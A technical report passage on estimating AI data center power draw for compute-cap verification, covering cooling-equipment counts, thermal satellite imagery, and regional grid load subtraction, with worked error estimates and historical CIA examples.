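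Barth and colleagues corrected their model for these errors before applying it to all of Manhattan. The remaining uncertainty (one standard deviation) was 51 percent for an average building but only about 2 percent for Manhattan as a whole. Adding up a hundred chillers at a data center often does not reduce the uncertainty in this way, because they are often all the same model, and an analyst who misjudges one will make the same error on the rest.

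The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus 1, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. The range includes the correct figure, but it would have been too wide to show whether the site was above or below a 300 MW cap. Epoch AI reduces this uncertainty where it can by comparing cooling with other evidence, as it did with six estimates for Stargate Abilene.

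### When the equipment is misread or invisible

Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause a larger error than the regression does. Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which it recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers, which do not evaporate water.

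Published details of the site suggest how the number became so large. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*, Fairwater cools its water with 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 m) across. These fans are slightly wider than those in Omaha and sweep about 1.23 times the area. If each one belonged to a cooling tower with the same capacity per unit of area, the total would be:

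**172 × 7.6 MW × 1.23 ≈ 1.6 GW**

Lockwood, whose website documents large computing systems, describes the machines as dry coolers and believes the site is a 450 MW project that Microsoft had already announced. If he is right, each fan serves about 2.6 MW, between a quarter and a third of the figure used in the tower calculation.

Fan size therefore does not reliably distinguish a tower from a dry cooler. Water use is a better clue, because an evaporative tower needs a constant supply and usually a treatment plant. Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* states that more than 90 percent of Fairwater uses closed-loop liquid cooling, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company filled the loop once, during construction. Water permits or visible vapor could help identify the equipment at a site whose owner has published nothing.

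Some data centers have no outdoor cooling equipment to count. Epoch AI excludes standard Amazon Web Services (AWS) buildings from its cooling model because they have no obvious fans outside. These buildings can still each hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. At an AWS campus in Manassas, Virginia, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found no visible chillers, dry coolers or towers, although the largest building has 50 MW of IT power. They believe AWS draws outside air in through slatted openings in the walls and blows it out through the roof.

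Microsoft and Meta have used similar designs. One standard Microsoft building cools 48 MW with outside air, adding moisture when the air is too warm. Epoch AI expects designs like these to become less practical as each cabinet of servers draws more power. For now, an analyst has to estimate the capacity of these buildings from the chips, the electrical equipment or permits.

Heat can also leave through pipes. Google cools a data center in Finland with seawater, and another Finnish site, run by the cloud company Nebius, sends heat to nearby homes. If the pipes carry away heat that fans would otherwise remove, counting fans gives too low an estimate.

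### Why cooling indicates capacity

Cooling equipment must be able to cool the servers at full load in the hottest weather the designer expects. Trane's design for Albuquerque, New Mexico, assumes outside air of 40 °C. On a cool night, chillers need less electricity to remove the same heat, and dry coolers can remove more heat. The site therefore has more cooling capacity than it needs for most of the year.

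Owners also install spare machines, so that one can fail or undergo maintenance without stopping the servers. One block of Trane's design needs 40 chillers to remove 116 MW of heat at the specified loads. The design also includes spare "swing" chillers that can serve either of the block's two water loops. If there were four, an analyst who counted all 44 chillers at 3 MW each would get 132 MW, about 14 percent too much. Spares look like the other chillers, so the analyst has to assume how many there are.

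Counting the fans that are turning gives a rough guide to the load only if the operator switches chillers off when the load falls. Trane notes that it is more efficient to keep more of them running at part load. In its example, running both halves of a chiller at about half capacity uses around 33 percent less power than running one half at full capacity. A site that follows this advice could have every fan turning while its servers do only half their maximum work.

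Images can still show that a building is operating. Epoch AI concluded that four buildings at another Google site were running in January 2026 because water vapor was rising from their cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* uses colored artifacts over some of the cooling tower fans as evidence that a Huawei data center in Hohhot, China, was running. These artifacts can appear because many satellites capture different colors a moment apart, and a turning blade moves between captures. Neither sign shows how much power the servers are using. Vapor is easier to see in cold, damp air, so a lack of visible vapor on a hot day doesn't show that a building is idle.

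The method is useful where an analyst has fewer local records, as at the Huawei site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's IT power capacity at 170 MW from images, the cooling model and company disclosures. If the servers run at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, which Epoch AI considers typical, they would draw roughly 100 to 135 MW on average.

For a power cap, cooling capacity is a less firm limit than a transmission line's rating. A company could install more servers than its cooling can support in summer and slow them down on hot days. In winter, the site might then exceed the estimate even if the analyst had rated every cooling unit correctly. Spraying water into the intake air of a dry cooler or chiller also raises its capacity in hot, dry weather. The estimate can also be too high, because a company may install cooling months before the servers arrive, as it may with a substation.

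### Sites that generate their own power

Private generation doesn't change the cooling estimate, because servers give off the same heat whatever supplies their electricity. Suppose a site's lines and transformers can import at most 150 MW, but the estimate of facility power from its cooling equipment is 250 MW. Even if that estimate were 1.4 times too high, the facility would draw 179 MW, which is still more than the grid connection can supply. The site probably has another source of power, or its owner installed the cooling before getting a larger grid connection. Images of turbines or of a substation under construction could show which explanation is right.

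The analyst has to leave out cooling equipment that belongs to the power plant. A simple gas turbine releases most of its waste heat through its exhaust stack, so it adds little to the count. But a combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, and it needs cooling towers or air-cooled condensers to turn the steam back into water. From above, this equipment can look just like a data center's. Following the pipes or checking which building the equipment stands beside helps the analyst tell the two apart.

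## What thermal infrared images can and cannot show

Cooling equipment changes temperature with the load, even when it looks the same. Hotter surfaces give off more thermal infrared radiation, so a thermal image depends on the site's load when the satellite passes. Wasil and colleagues hope to find concealed data centers this way because the heat from computing hardware is hard to mask. Thermal images often show whether a site is running, but they are much less useful for estimating how many megawatts it uses, because nearly all the heat leaves in moving air or water rather than as radiation.

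### How a sensor measures temperature

A thermal sensor measures radiance, the radiation arriving from one direction within a band of wavelengths. Planck's law gives the radiance of a perfect emitter at any temperature. If the ground were a perfect emitter and there were no air above it, software could simply find the temperature that matches the measurement. The real signal has more parts:

**Radiance at sensor = transmission × [emissivity × ideal radiance + (1 − emissivity) × sky radiance] + radiance of the air**

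Ideal radiance is what a perfect emitter at the surface's temperature would give off, and emissivity is the fraction of that radiance the real surface gives off. The surface also reflects some infrared radiation from the sky. Transmission is the fraction of the emitted and reflected radiation that gets through the atmosphere, which adds radiation of its own. To calculate the surface temperature, an analyst has to estimate the emissivity, the reflected radiation, the transmission and the radiation added by the atmosphere.

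Concrete, asphalt and vegetation have emissivities above 0.9, but bare metal can be below 0.3. A bare metal roof mostly reflects the cold sky, so it can look far colder than it is. Even a small error in the assumed emissivity matters. If an analyst assumes 0.95 for a surface at 300 K (27 °C) whose emissivity is actually 0.90, a measurement at a wavelength of 11 micrometers (µm) would give about 296 K, before allowing for the reflected sky. That 4 K error is as large as many of the temperature differences an analyst hopes to find at a data center.

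Humid air absorbs some of the surface's radiation and emits radiation at its own temperature, which reduces the contrast between warm and cool objects. Some satellites correct for this by measuring in two bands, near 11 and 12 µm, because water vapor affects the two differently. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that HotSat-2, the sharpest commercial thermal satellite, lacks these bands because it works at about 3.7 to 5 µm. Skipping the corrections shifts the absolute temperatures but may preserve the pattern of warm and cool areas. *HeatMat* (2026), which simulates heat in cities, compared its results for part of Detroit with an uncorrected satellite image and found similar patterns but different absolute values.

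Weather also changes the temperature of the surface itself. Suppose waste heat supplies 150 watts to each square meter of a roof, and the roof loses 15 watts per square meter for each degree it is above the air temperature. The roof will then settle at 10 °C above the air temperature. If the wind picks up and doubles the rate of heat loss, the difference falls to 5 °C, even though the servers are drawing as much power as before. Sunlight can make an idle building look hot. The best time for an image is therefore shortly before dawn on a calm, clear night, when roofs and paving have lost most of the previous day's warmth.

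Comparing surfaces within one image reduces some measurement errors. If a data center's roof and a nearby warehouse roof are made of the same material, humidity and emissivity cause nearly the same error in both readings, so the errors mostly cancel.

### Satellites, aircraft and drones

Each pixel in the free satellite images covers an area larger than most cooling equipment. The US government's Landsat satellites take their routine images in mid-morning, and each satellite returns to the same place every 16 days. ECOSTRESS, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, passes over at different hours on different days. *Land cover modulates the relationship between ECOSTRESS land surface temperature* (2026), from NASA's LCLUC research program, reports that its data span the whole daily cycle.

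| Sensor | Wavelength | Pixel size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | About 10.6–12.5 µm | 100 m | Every 8 days with both satellites |
| ECOSTRESS | About 8–12.5 µm | About 70 m | Every few days, at varying hours |
| HotSat-1 (2023) | 3.7–5 µm at night, 4.5–5 µm by day | 3.5–6.8 m | Every 1–2 days |
| HotSat-2 | About 3.7–5 µm | 3.5 m | Day and night |
| Typical camera on an aircraft at 1,000 m | About 8–14 µm | About 0.9 m | On demand |
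| Typical camera on a drone at 100 m | About 8–14 µm | About 0.09 m | On demand |

The last two rows assume a common type of camera, with 12 µm detector pixels and a 13.5 mm lens. Hydrosat (2026), a commercial operator, offers a product between Landsat and HotSat in resolution, with 30 m pixels and a claimed error of less than 2 K.

SatVu, a British company, owns the HotSat satellites. According to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, the first one could detect temperature differences of 2 °C or less. It could photograph a site daily only by looking up to 45 degrees to the side, which stretched its pixels to 6.8 m. It failed in December 2023, after six months. HotSat-2 went into orbit in March 2026, and SatNews (2026) reports that commercial service began on June 29. SatVu plans to have ten or more satellites within two to three years and expects them to observe important sites up to 20 times a day.

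Pixel size matters because a sensor averages everything inside a pixel. An air-cooled chiller 10 m long and 2.5 m wide covers 0.25 percent of a Landsat pixel. If it is 10 K warmer than the rest of the pixel, it raises the average by only 0.025 K. The same chiller covers about two HotSat-2 pixels, so a row of chillers should show up clearly, though neighboring ones may merge. A drone can show individual fans, but it has to fly close to the site, which a foreign government would rarely allow.

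High-resolution satellites are also poorly suited to searching for unknown sites. HotSat-1 could take 200 scenes a day of about 16 square kilometers each, so covering the 48 contiguous US states once would have taken it about seven years, even without clouds. An analyst therefore needs another reason to look at a place before ordering an image.

### Why an image is not a heat meter

Even a perfect temperature map would account for very little of a data center's heat. The radiation from an ideal surface is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature:

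**Extra radiation = σ × (T₁⁴ − T₀⁴)**

Here σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per K⁴. A surface at 305 K, surrounded by others at 295 K, radiates about 61 watts per square meter more than they do. Now suppose a site draws 300 MW and has 20,000 square meters of roof and cooling equipment at that higher temperature:

**61 W × 20,000 = 1.2 MW**

The extra radiation is 0.4 percent of the site's heat. To radiate all 300 MW, the same area would have to reach about 450 °C.

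At an air-cooled site, moving air carries away most of the remaining heat. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that condensers at data centers in the Phoenix area blow out air 14 to 25 °F (8 to 14 °C) warmer than their surroundings. Air is nearly transparent at the wavelengths these sensors use, so the image shows the fans, coils and casings that the air has warmed, but hardly any of the air itself.

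The ratio of total heat to radiated heat depends on how the site runs its fans, so an analyst can't reliably get the total by multiplying the radiated heat by a fixed factor, here 250. If the operator doubles the airflow, the air leaves 5 °C warmer than it entered instead of 10 °C, and the equipment looks cooler. The extra radiation then falls to about 0.6 MW, and an analyst using the factor of 250 would estimate 150 MW for a site that still draws 300 MW.

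Evaporation makes it harder to convert a thermal image into a power estimate. A cooling tower that removed 300 MW of heat entirely by evaporation would turn about 125 kg of water into vapor per second. On a hot, dry afternoon, the air leaving the tower can be cooler than the air outside, so a tower removing a lot of heat may look colder than the parking lot beside it.

If the operator shared its meter readings, the analyst could learn how that site's temperature relates to its power draw in different weather. But if an agreement gave inspectors access to the meters, they would have little need for the images.

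### What thermal images do well

Thermal images are most reliable for telling a running plant from an idle one. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) describes an image of a refinery in Santiago de Cuba that HotSat-2 took on April 25, 2026, two days before the Cuban government announced that the refinery had restarted. SatVu also says an image shows the Gorgon gas plant in Australia "running at 50% operational capacity", but it gives no method, margin of error or figure from the operator to check against.

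Refineries and gas plants are easier to assess from thermal images than data centers, because they have furnaces and flares at hundreds of degrees. *HotSat Imager*, an entry in the World Meteorological Organization's database of satellite instruments, rates HotSat's type of sensor "high" for measuring the temperature of fires but only "fair" for land surfaces. Gas turbines should also be easier to assess than servers because they run hotter, and thermal flights over Colossus have recorded hot turbines.

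Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to help determine when a data center started operating and what kind of cooling and power equipment it has. The images can also show how many units are warm, and a unit that stays cold over several visits may be a spare. The number of warm units is a weak guide to load, as is the number of turning fans, because some operators run every chiller at part load.

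Tracking one site over time is more promising. An analyst can compare images from calm nights in the same season. If a building that was as warm as the warehouse next door is now 6 K warmer, its equipment has probably started up. If the building later cools to 3 K above the warehouse, the load may have fallen, or the operator may have turned up the fans.

Servers run through the night, while offices empty and cool. But a data center's chillers and dry coolers release heat into outside air, so their temperature rises and falls with the weather. The difference between the equipment and its surroundings should be steadier, at least at night, though it still depends on wind, fan speed and load. Refineries, cold stores and many factories also run around the clock, so they could look similar. Testing whether data centers can be told apart from such plants would require comparing them over many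 nights, which Landsat's routine mid-morning images don't allow. Until someone runs that test, a steady excess of heat is only a reason to look more closely at a building.

A data center's operator cannot avoid releasing heat, but can make it harder to detect by spreading it through more air or water, which lowers the temperature. A 6 MW site, the size that Scher and Thiergart consider for distributed training, also releases no more heat than many large industrial buildings.

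### Do data centers warm the land around them?

If waste heat measurably warmed the ground for kilometers around a data center, analysts could study it with free satellite data too coarse to resolve the cooling equipment. Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026) report warming on this scale in a preprint, *The data heat island effect*. They used land surface temperatures from NASA's MODIS instruments for 2004 to 2024, on a 500 m grid. They began with more than 11,000 data center locations and kept the 8,472 outside dense urban areas. After removing seasonal effects and outliers, they compared the temperature at each site when it opened with the site's average over the preceding months or years.

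The land surface was 2.07 °C warmer on average than in the previous five years, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The average rise was still 1 °C 4.5 km away, and the effect extended to about 10 km. The preprint assumes waste heat caused the warming and has no comparison group of other new buildings.

Andy Masley, who writes about AI and the environment, argues that the satellites were measuring new roofs and paving. A pixel 500 m across covers 250,000 square meters. If roofs and asphalt are 20 °C warmer than grass on a sunny day, paving or building over 25,000 square meters would raise the pixel's average by 2 °C, and covering 112,500 square meters would raise it by 9 °C. Both areas are plausible for a data center with its parking lots. Warehouses and roads are often built in the same districts, which could explain why the warming extends so far. According to Fortune (2026), other independent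 researchers have raised a similar objection.

Masley also calculates that if all the heat from a 100 MW site went into the ground within 1.6 km, it would supply about 12.5 watts per square meter. Sustaining the 1.5 °C of warming that the preprint reports at that distance would take at least 15 watts per square meter. He estimates that only 2 to 5 percent of the heat would reach the ground, enough to warm it by 0.02 to 0.05 °C.

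That calculation covers a wide circle, but waste heat is more concentrated in the pixel that contains the data center. Most of the sites were small, however, at around 10 to 20 MW, according to *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge, 2026), an analysis for the industry body Uptime Institute. If 5 percent of the heat from a 15 MW site reached the ground within a single pixel, it would supply 3 watts per square meter. At Masley's rate of 12.5 watts per degree, that would warm the pixel by about 0.24 °C, roughly an eighth of the average rise. For a 300 MW campus covering a square kilometer, the same assumption gives 1.2 °C. Waste heat could therefore matter at the largest new sites, although the result depends heavily on the guess of 5 percent.

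The timing of the warming fits neither explanation. The preprint shows a sudden jump when the data centers opened, but builders put up roofs months earlier, and servers usually arrive over months or years. Masley first suggested that roofs and parking lots come at the end of construction. He withdrew the part about roofs after people who know more about construction told him that a finished roof is often cooler than a construction site. He also suspects that the recorded opening dates are imprecise, but errors in the dates should make a sudden jump look gradual rather than create one.

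Every site warmed by at least 0.3 °C, which is also odd. Ordinary weather makes many months cooler than average, so some of several thousand sites should have cooled. Part of the pattern may come from the way Marinoni and colleagues processed the data. New roofs and paving can account for the size of the average rise, which waste heat probably cannot, but the jump remains unexplained. Comparing the sites with warehouses that opened in the same years, or using only night images, would help identify the cause.

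The Arizona State University study is better evidence of the heat itself, because the researchers measured air upwind and downwind of data centers at the same time. They drove cars with temperature sensors around four sites of 36 to 169 MW between June and October 2025. The downwind air was 1.3 to 1.6 °F (0.7 to 0.9 °C) warmer on average and at most 4 °F (2.2 °C) warmer, and the difference was detectable up to about 500 m (a third of a mile) from a site. Some of the difference may come from air passing over hot roofs and paving. These sites were larger than most in the preprint, so if their effect on the air fades within about 500 m, waste heat seems unlikely to warm the ground 4.5 km away.

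### What analysts have learned from nuclear reactors

Nuclear power plants discard about two thirds of their heat, often into a river or the sea, and analysts have used the warm water to tell whether reactors are running. In principle they could also calculate how much heat a reactor releases, using the air cooling equation with the flow and specific heat of water instead of air.

A thermal image gives, at best, the rise in the water's temperature. The analyst has to get the flow rate from the pumps or documents. If the rise is 7 K with an error of 2 K, and the flow rate is uncertain by 20 percent, the combined error is about 35 percent. Even that assumes the sensor measures the water before it mixes with the river.

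Vapor from a cooling tower at Yongbyon in North Korea once showed when the main reactor was running. After North Korea demolished the tower in 2008, analysts turned to the warm water the site releases into a nearby river. The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026) reports that SatVu's images of the site showed increased activity as river water cooled the reactors. The claim comes from an account of the company's work and includes no power estimate or margin of error.

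*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* cites research from 2006 that used Landsat and a weather satellite sensor to track warm water from South Korea's Younggwang plant up to 100 km from the outfall. The plant's capacity was about 5,900 MW, so at full output it would have released roughly 12,000 MW of waste heat. The research showed that satellites can detect and follow the warm water, which is much easier than measuring the plant's power.

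The paper's underwater data centers would draw 150 to 200 MW, so they would release one eightieth to one sixtieth as much heat as Younggwang. Younggwang also discharges its water at one point on the surface, while separate underwater units could release theirs at depth. Removing 200 MW of heat takes about 4.8 cubic meters of seawater per second if the water warms by 10 °C. After mixing with ten times as much cold water, it is less than 1 °C warmer than the sea around it. HotSat-1, with a stated sensitivity of 2 °C or better, might not have detected that difference.

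## Estimating draw from grid statistics

The meter at a data center's grid connection measures how much power the site imports, but utilities rarely publish one customer's readings. Grid operators do publish figures for whole regions, so an analyst can estimate how much power a region would have used without the data center and subtract that from what the region did use. The result is an estimate of the site's draw, which a count of transformers or fans cannot provide, but it is useful only if the draw is large compared with the error in the regional estimate.

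### What grid operators and utilities publish

Load is the total power that customers in an area draw. In the US, the organizations that balance supply and demand report it hourly to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, which publishes it soon afterward. The areas these organizations cover range from a single city to several states. European grid operators publish hourly load for each country or price zone.

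| Figure | Smallest area it usually covers | Typical delay | What it can show about one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly load | A utility or grid zone | Hours to days | A change in a total that includes the site |
| Local prices | One point on the grid | Minutes | Crowded power lines nearby |
| Connection requests | A project or a zone | Weeks to months | The capacity a developer wants |
| Utility filings and statements | A utility, sometimes one customer | Months | Contracted power or annual sales |
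| National surveys | A region or country | A year or more | Very little |

US grid operators that run power markets publish separate prices for many points on the grid. When the lines into an area are full, the operator has to run more expensive generators nearby, and the local price rises above the price elsewhere. A new data center can cause this, but so can a heat wave or a broken generator. When the lines have spare capacity, 100 MW of extra load barely changes the price. Prices can help an analyst work out when a large load started, but not how large it is.

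Connection requests are a poor guide to draw because many of the projects never open. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes special tariffs and other measures meant to weed out speculative projects. The US Department of Energy wants better tracking of requests made to PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states. The department argued that following each project until it enters service, shrinks or is cancelled would help assign the cost of new power plants (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

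Contracts are firmer than requests, but they also describe capacity rather than draw. Broadband Breakfast's *NARUC's Tony Clark Guards State Rate Authority* (2026) reports that new data centers above 25 MW in AEP's Ohio territory must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they subscribe to, whether or not they use it. A site that subscribed to 100 MW and drew 40 MW would still pay for 85 MW, so an analyst who inferred its draw from its bill could overestimate it by a factor of about two.

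Annual utility filings may soon become more useful. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would require utilities to report their electricity sales to data centers separately. Congress approved the bill and sent it to the president in early December 2026 (Patel, 2026, *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump*). If a utility serves only one data center and reports sales to data centers of 876,000 megawatt-hours in a year, dividing by 8,760 hours gives an average grid import of 100 MW. The figure would be published months late and would not show peaks, and officials might withhold it because it identifies one customer.

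PJM has also proposed a registry of large users, whose power it could cut during shortages (Aton, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, 2026). Outside analysts would benefit only if PJM published the entries. By December 2026 federal regulators had approved a requirement for utilities to report users of 50 MW or more to a registry, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (*美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*, 2026).

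### What official surveys reveal

EIA has been trying to survey data centers directly. It began a survey of cryptocurrency mines in 2024 under emergency powers, but halted it after two mining companies sued, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*. In March 2026 it launched voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC area, where it had identified 196 companies that operate data centers (EIA 2026). EIA's administrator told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the pilots were a step toward a mandatory national survey and would ask about on-site generation.

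On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, which Voltgrid News describes in *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The survey would cover every US data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW, about 1,400 respondents by EIA's estimate. Starting in 2027, they would report each year on the previous year. The form still needs federal approval, and the proposal leaves open whether responses would be mandatory. EIA would publish only aggregate figures, so the survey could not show whether a particular site had exceeded a power cap. It could give analysts a national total to check the sum of their own estimates against.

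Existing national totals depend heavily on assumptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report's figure of 176 terawatt-hours (TWh) for US data centers in 2023, an average of 20 GW. The Vanguard USA's *Study: 403 US Hyperscale Data Centers Used About 82 TWh* describes newer research by Gianluca Guidi and colleagues on 403 of the largest sites. Their central estimate for the year to April 2025 was 82 TWh, or about 23 MW per site, but it ranged from 68 to 99 TWh depending on the assumed load. An estimate that assumes the load cannot be used to check whether the sites kept to a limit on draw.

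Data center owners in Texas have been reluctant to publish figures for individual sites. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, sent a survey of more than 250 questions to over 400 data center projects. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95 percent responded, but by December 3 only six had indicated they were open to publishing their answers. ERCOT offered to replace exact coordinates with the county name because some owners worried about revealing their locations.

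An EU regulation adopted in 2024 requires data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report their energy use every year. The public can see totals for each country and for the EU as a whole, but figures for individual sites are confidential. The rule has the same limitation as the American proposal, although its threshold is half as high.

China's National Energy Administration publishes monthly electricity consumption for the whole country and for broad sectors of the economy. These totals can show growth in the computing industry's demand, but not the draw of one site. Wasil and colleagues cite economists who compared China's energy consumption with its reported economic growth and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. Those economists used energy data to check another statistic, but an analyst checking an AI agreement would also have to consider whether the government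 had altered the energy data.

### Subtracting the expected load

Hourly load is the best of these figures for estimating draw. The analyst starts with two or three years of data from before the data center opened and fits a statistical model that predicts load from temperature, humidity, the hour, the day of the week, holidays and the season. The analyst then enters the weather from after the opening and compares the prediction with what happened:

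**Unexplained load = measured load − expected load**

A data center that starts suddenly should appear as a step in the unexplained load. Servers run all night, so the step should be about as large at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m. Images of the site can supply a likely opening date, and checking for a step at that date is safer than searching years of data for any step that fits. The analyst should also run the same test on dates when nothing opened. If steps of the same size are common on those dates, the step at the opening date is only weak evidence of the data center's draw.

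Suppose a 100 MW data center opens in a region with an average load of 20 GW, and the model's hourly errors have a standard deviation of 2 percent of that load, or 400 MW. The site adds 0.5 percent to the region's load, a quarter of the standard deviation, so one hour of data is not enough to detect it.

Averaging over many hours helps if the errors in different hours are independent, because overestimates and underestimates then cancel:

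**Error in the average = error in one hour ÷ √(number of hours)**

After 16 hours the error would be 100 MW, as large as the site's draw. After 144 hours (six days) it would be 33 MW, and a 100 MW step would be three times the error, large enough to stand out.

Real errors last longer than an hour. A model that underestimates air conditioning in humid weather will be wrong in the same direction until the weather changes. The third column below assumes a correlation of 0.95 between errors in consecutive hours, so about half of an error remains after 13 or 14 hours. The last column adds a constant error of 100 MW, which could come from a new factory missing from the model.

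| Averaging period | Independent errors | Errors that fade slowly | Same, plus a constant 100 MW error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 400 MW | 400 MW | 412 MW |
| 1 day | 82 MW | 332 MW | 347 MW |
| 1 week | 31 MW | 181 MW | 207 MW |
| 30 days | 15 MW | 92 MW | 136 MW |
| 1 year | 4 MW | 27 MW | 103 MW |

When errors fade slowly, averaging a month of data still leaves an error nearly as large as the data center's load. Directly comparing the month before the opening with the month after gives a larger error, about 130 MW, because both averages contain errors. A year of data would be enough if nothing else had changed, but something usually does. Growth of 1 percent in the region's ordinary demand would add 200 MW, twice the site's load, while new rooftop solar panels would lower the measured load on sunny days. Averaging cannot remove the errors from such changes if they last as long as the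 data center has been open.

The load may not appear all at once either. If the owner installs servers over ten months, the site adds only 10 MW a month, which looks like ordinary growth.

### When the method works better

Correlated errors make a sudden change in load easier to detect, because neighboring hours share most of their error and it largely cancels when the analyst subtracts one hour from the next. With the same correlation of 0.95, the error in the hourly change is about 126 MW, compared with 400 MW for the load itself. The analyst still could not see 100 MW switch off, but 500 MW would be obvious. This method measures only the change in draw, so it does not show how much load remains.

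A neighboring region with similar weather can serve as a control. If the model's errors in two 20 GW regions have a correlation of 0.9, the error in the difference between them is about 179 MW. The comparison also removes some slower changes that affect both regions, such as a recession. It fails if another data center opens in the control region.

Load data for a smaller area help more than either technique. In a utility with an average load of 1 GW, a 2 percent error is 20 MW, so the 100 MW site would stand out within an hour. Small areas are usually harder to predict, but even a 5 percent error would be only 50 MW. The analyst should therefore use the smallest zone that is certain to include the site.

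The size of the data center matters in the same way. In the 20 GW region, a campus's 1 GW draw would be two and a half times the hourly error and, after a week of averaging, about five times the error in the table's last column. Finding such a campus is easier than checking its draw against a cap. If the cap were 950 MW, the analyst would have to detect an excess of 50 MW, half the draw of the 100 MW site that was hard to find.

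The shape of the extra load is even harder to measure than its size. If the region's load is 14 GW at night and 24 GW in the afternoon, ordinary growth of 0.5 percent would add 70 MW at night and 120 MW in the afternoon, while a data center with a constant draw of 100 MW would add the same amount at both times. To tell them apart, the analyst has to detect whether the increase is 50 MW larger in the afternoon than at night.

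A real data center's draw rises in hot weather because cooling takes more power. One with a steady 70 MW of IT load might draw 98 MW on a hot afternoon and about 80 MW on a cool night. The model could count the extra 18 MW as household air conditioning and leave it out of the estimate.

### Flat loads that are not data centers for AI

Even a clear, flat block of load could be a cryptocurrency mine rather than an AI data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites EIA's count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the US, with a combined estimated capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW each, and some have as much as 500 MW, so a 100 MW step in regional load could easily be a new mine.

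A cryptocurrency mine runs computers around the clock, as an AI data center does. Many mines switch off when electricity is expensive, which helps an analyst recognize them, but AI data centers may also agree to cut their load when the grid is short of power. A company that replaces mining machines with AI servers can keep the same connection and draw the same power. Regional load would then not change, and an analyst could not detect the conversion from it.

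Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten add large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold stores to this list for sites of around 1 MW. They conclude that load alone cannot identify a site as an AI facility at any size they examine, from 100 kW to 10 MW.

New official statistics may not separate AI from cryptocurrency mining either. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) explains that the bill's reporting rule covers sites that mainly house computing equipment and lists cryptocurrency among their uses. A utility's reported sales to data centers could therefore rise because of mining.

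This matters less at a known site, where images and permits can show what else is connected nearby. The remaining difficulty is separating the site's load from everyone else's. Koopmanschap and Barten note that monitoring individual customers' power use requires the utility's cooperation, which an analyst investigating a hostile state would not have.

Sensors might provide some information without that cooperation. Wasil and colleagues mention devices that measure activity on the grid, but do not specify what the devices would record. Frequency and voltage are candidates, since anyone can measure them at an ordinary outlet. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the frequency falls slightly across the whole connected grid, so one sensor cannot locate the cause. Voltage changes are more local, but utilities run equipment that corrects them. Both are better for detecting a sudden change than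 for measuring a steady load, because the grid soon adjusts to a data center that keeps drawing 100 MW.

### How the CIA narrowed the problem

The CIA faced a similar subtraction problem in the 1950s. The amount of material a Soviet uranium or plutonium plant could produce was proportional to the electricity it used, so the agency wanted to know how much power the plants in the Urals received. According to Lowenhaupt, the agency's economists tried to estimate the region's total generation and ordinary consumption, and attribute the difference to the nuclear plants. Charles Reeves, the former Boston Edison engineer, worked on the flow of power through individual lines. Managers doubted that the two methods, even together, would give reliable figures.

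Reeves's photograph came from the July 1958 issue of the magazine *Ogonëk* and showed the control room in Sverdlovsk. He knew the Kama hydroelectric plant from a diagram in a Soviet trade journal and recognized it in the photograph by its line connections. Soviet publications reported that two 220 kV lines ran from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, so he could identify that substation and then the stations connected to it. He later found another copy, cropped slightly higher, from which he inferred a large substation at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of the enrichment plant.

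Reeves's finding that one power station supplied only nuclear sites depended on the length of a power line. A Soviet anniversary book described a 102-mile line from the station at Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk", but when Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad, he arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk instead. A balloon photograph then showed that the line bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil, so he no longer had to estimate how much power ordinary customers along the route used.

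Reeves was less certain about the smaller sites. For the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym, he estimated 150 MW, plus or minus 30 percent, which is twice the margin he gave for the enrichment plant. He thought the site near Nizhnyaya Tura used up to 100 MW. U-2 photographs later supported his estimate for the enrichment plant, which was his largest, but clouds hid Kyshtym, and no check of the Nizhnyaya Tura estimate was reported.

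The enrichment plant's size also made it easier to study than most data centers. The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, a later study based on aerial and satellite photographs, put the region's generating capacity at about 6,500 MW. The plant's estimated 1,000 MW is 15 percent of that, whereas the 100 MW data center in the example is 0.5 percent of its region's average load. Reeves still needed about five months to work out the diagram and its implications, and a history of the plants' power supply from 1947 to 1957 took another year of work with the economists. That was fast enough to estimate a uranium stockpile but would be far too slow to enforce a limit on hourly draw.

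## How private generation breaks a grid-based estimate

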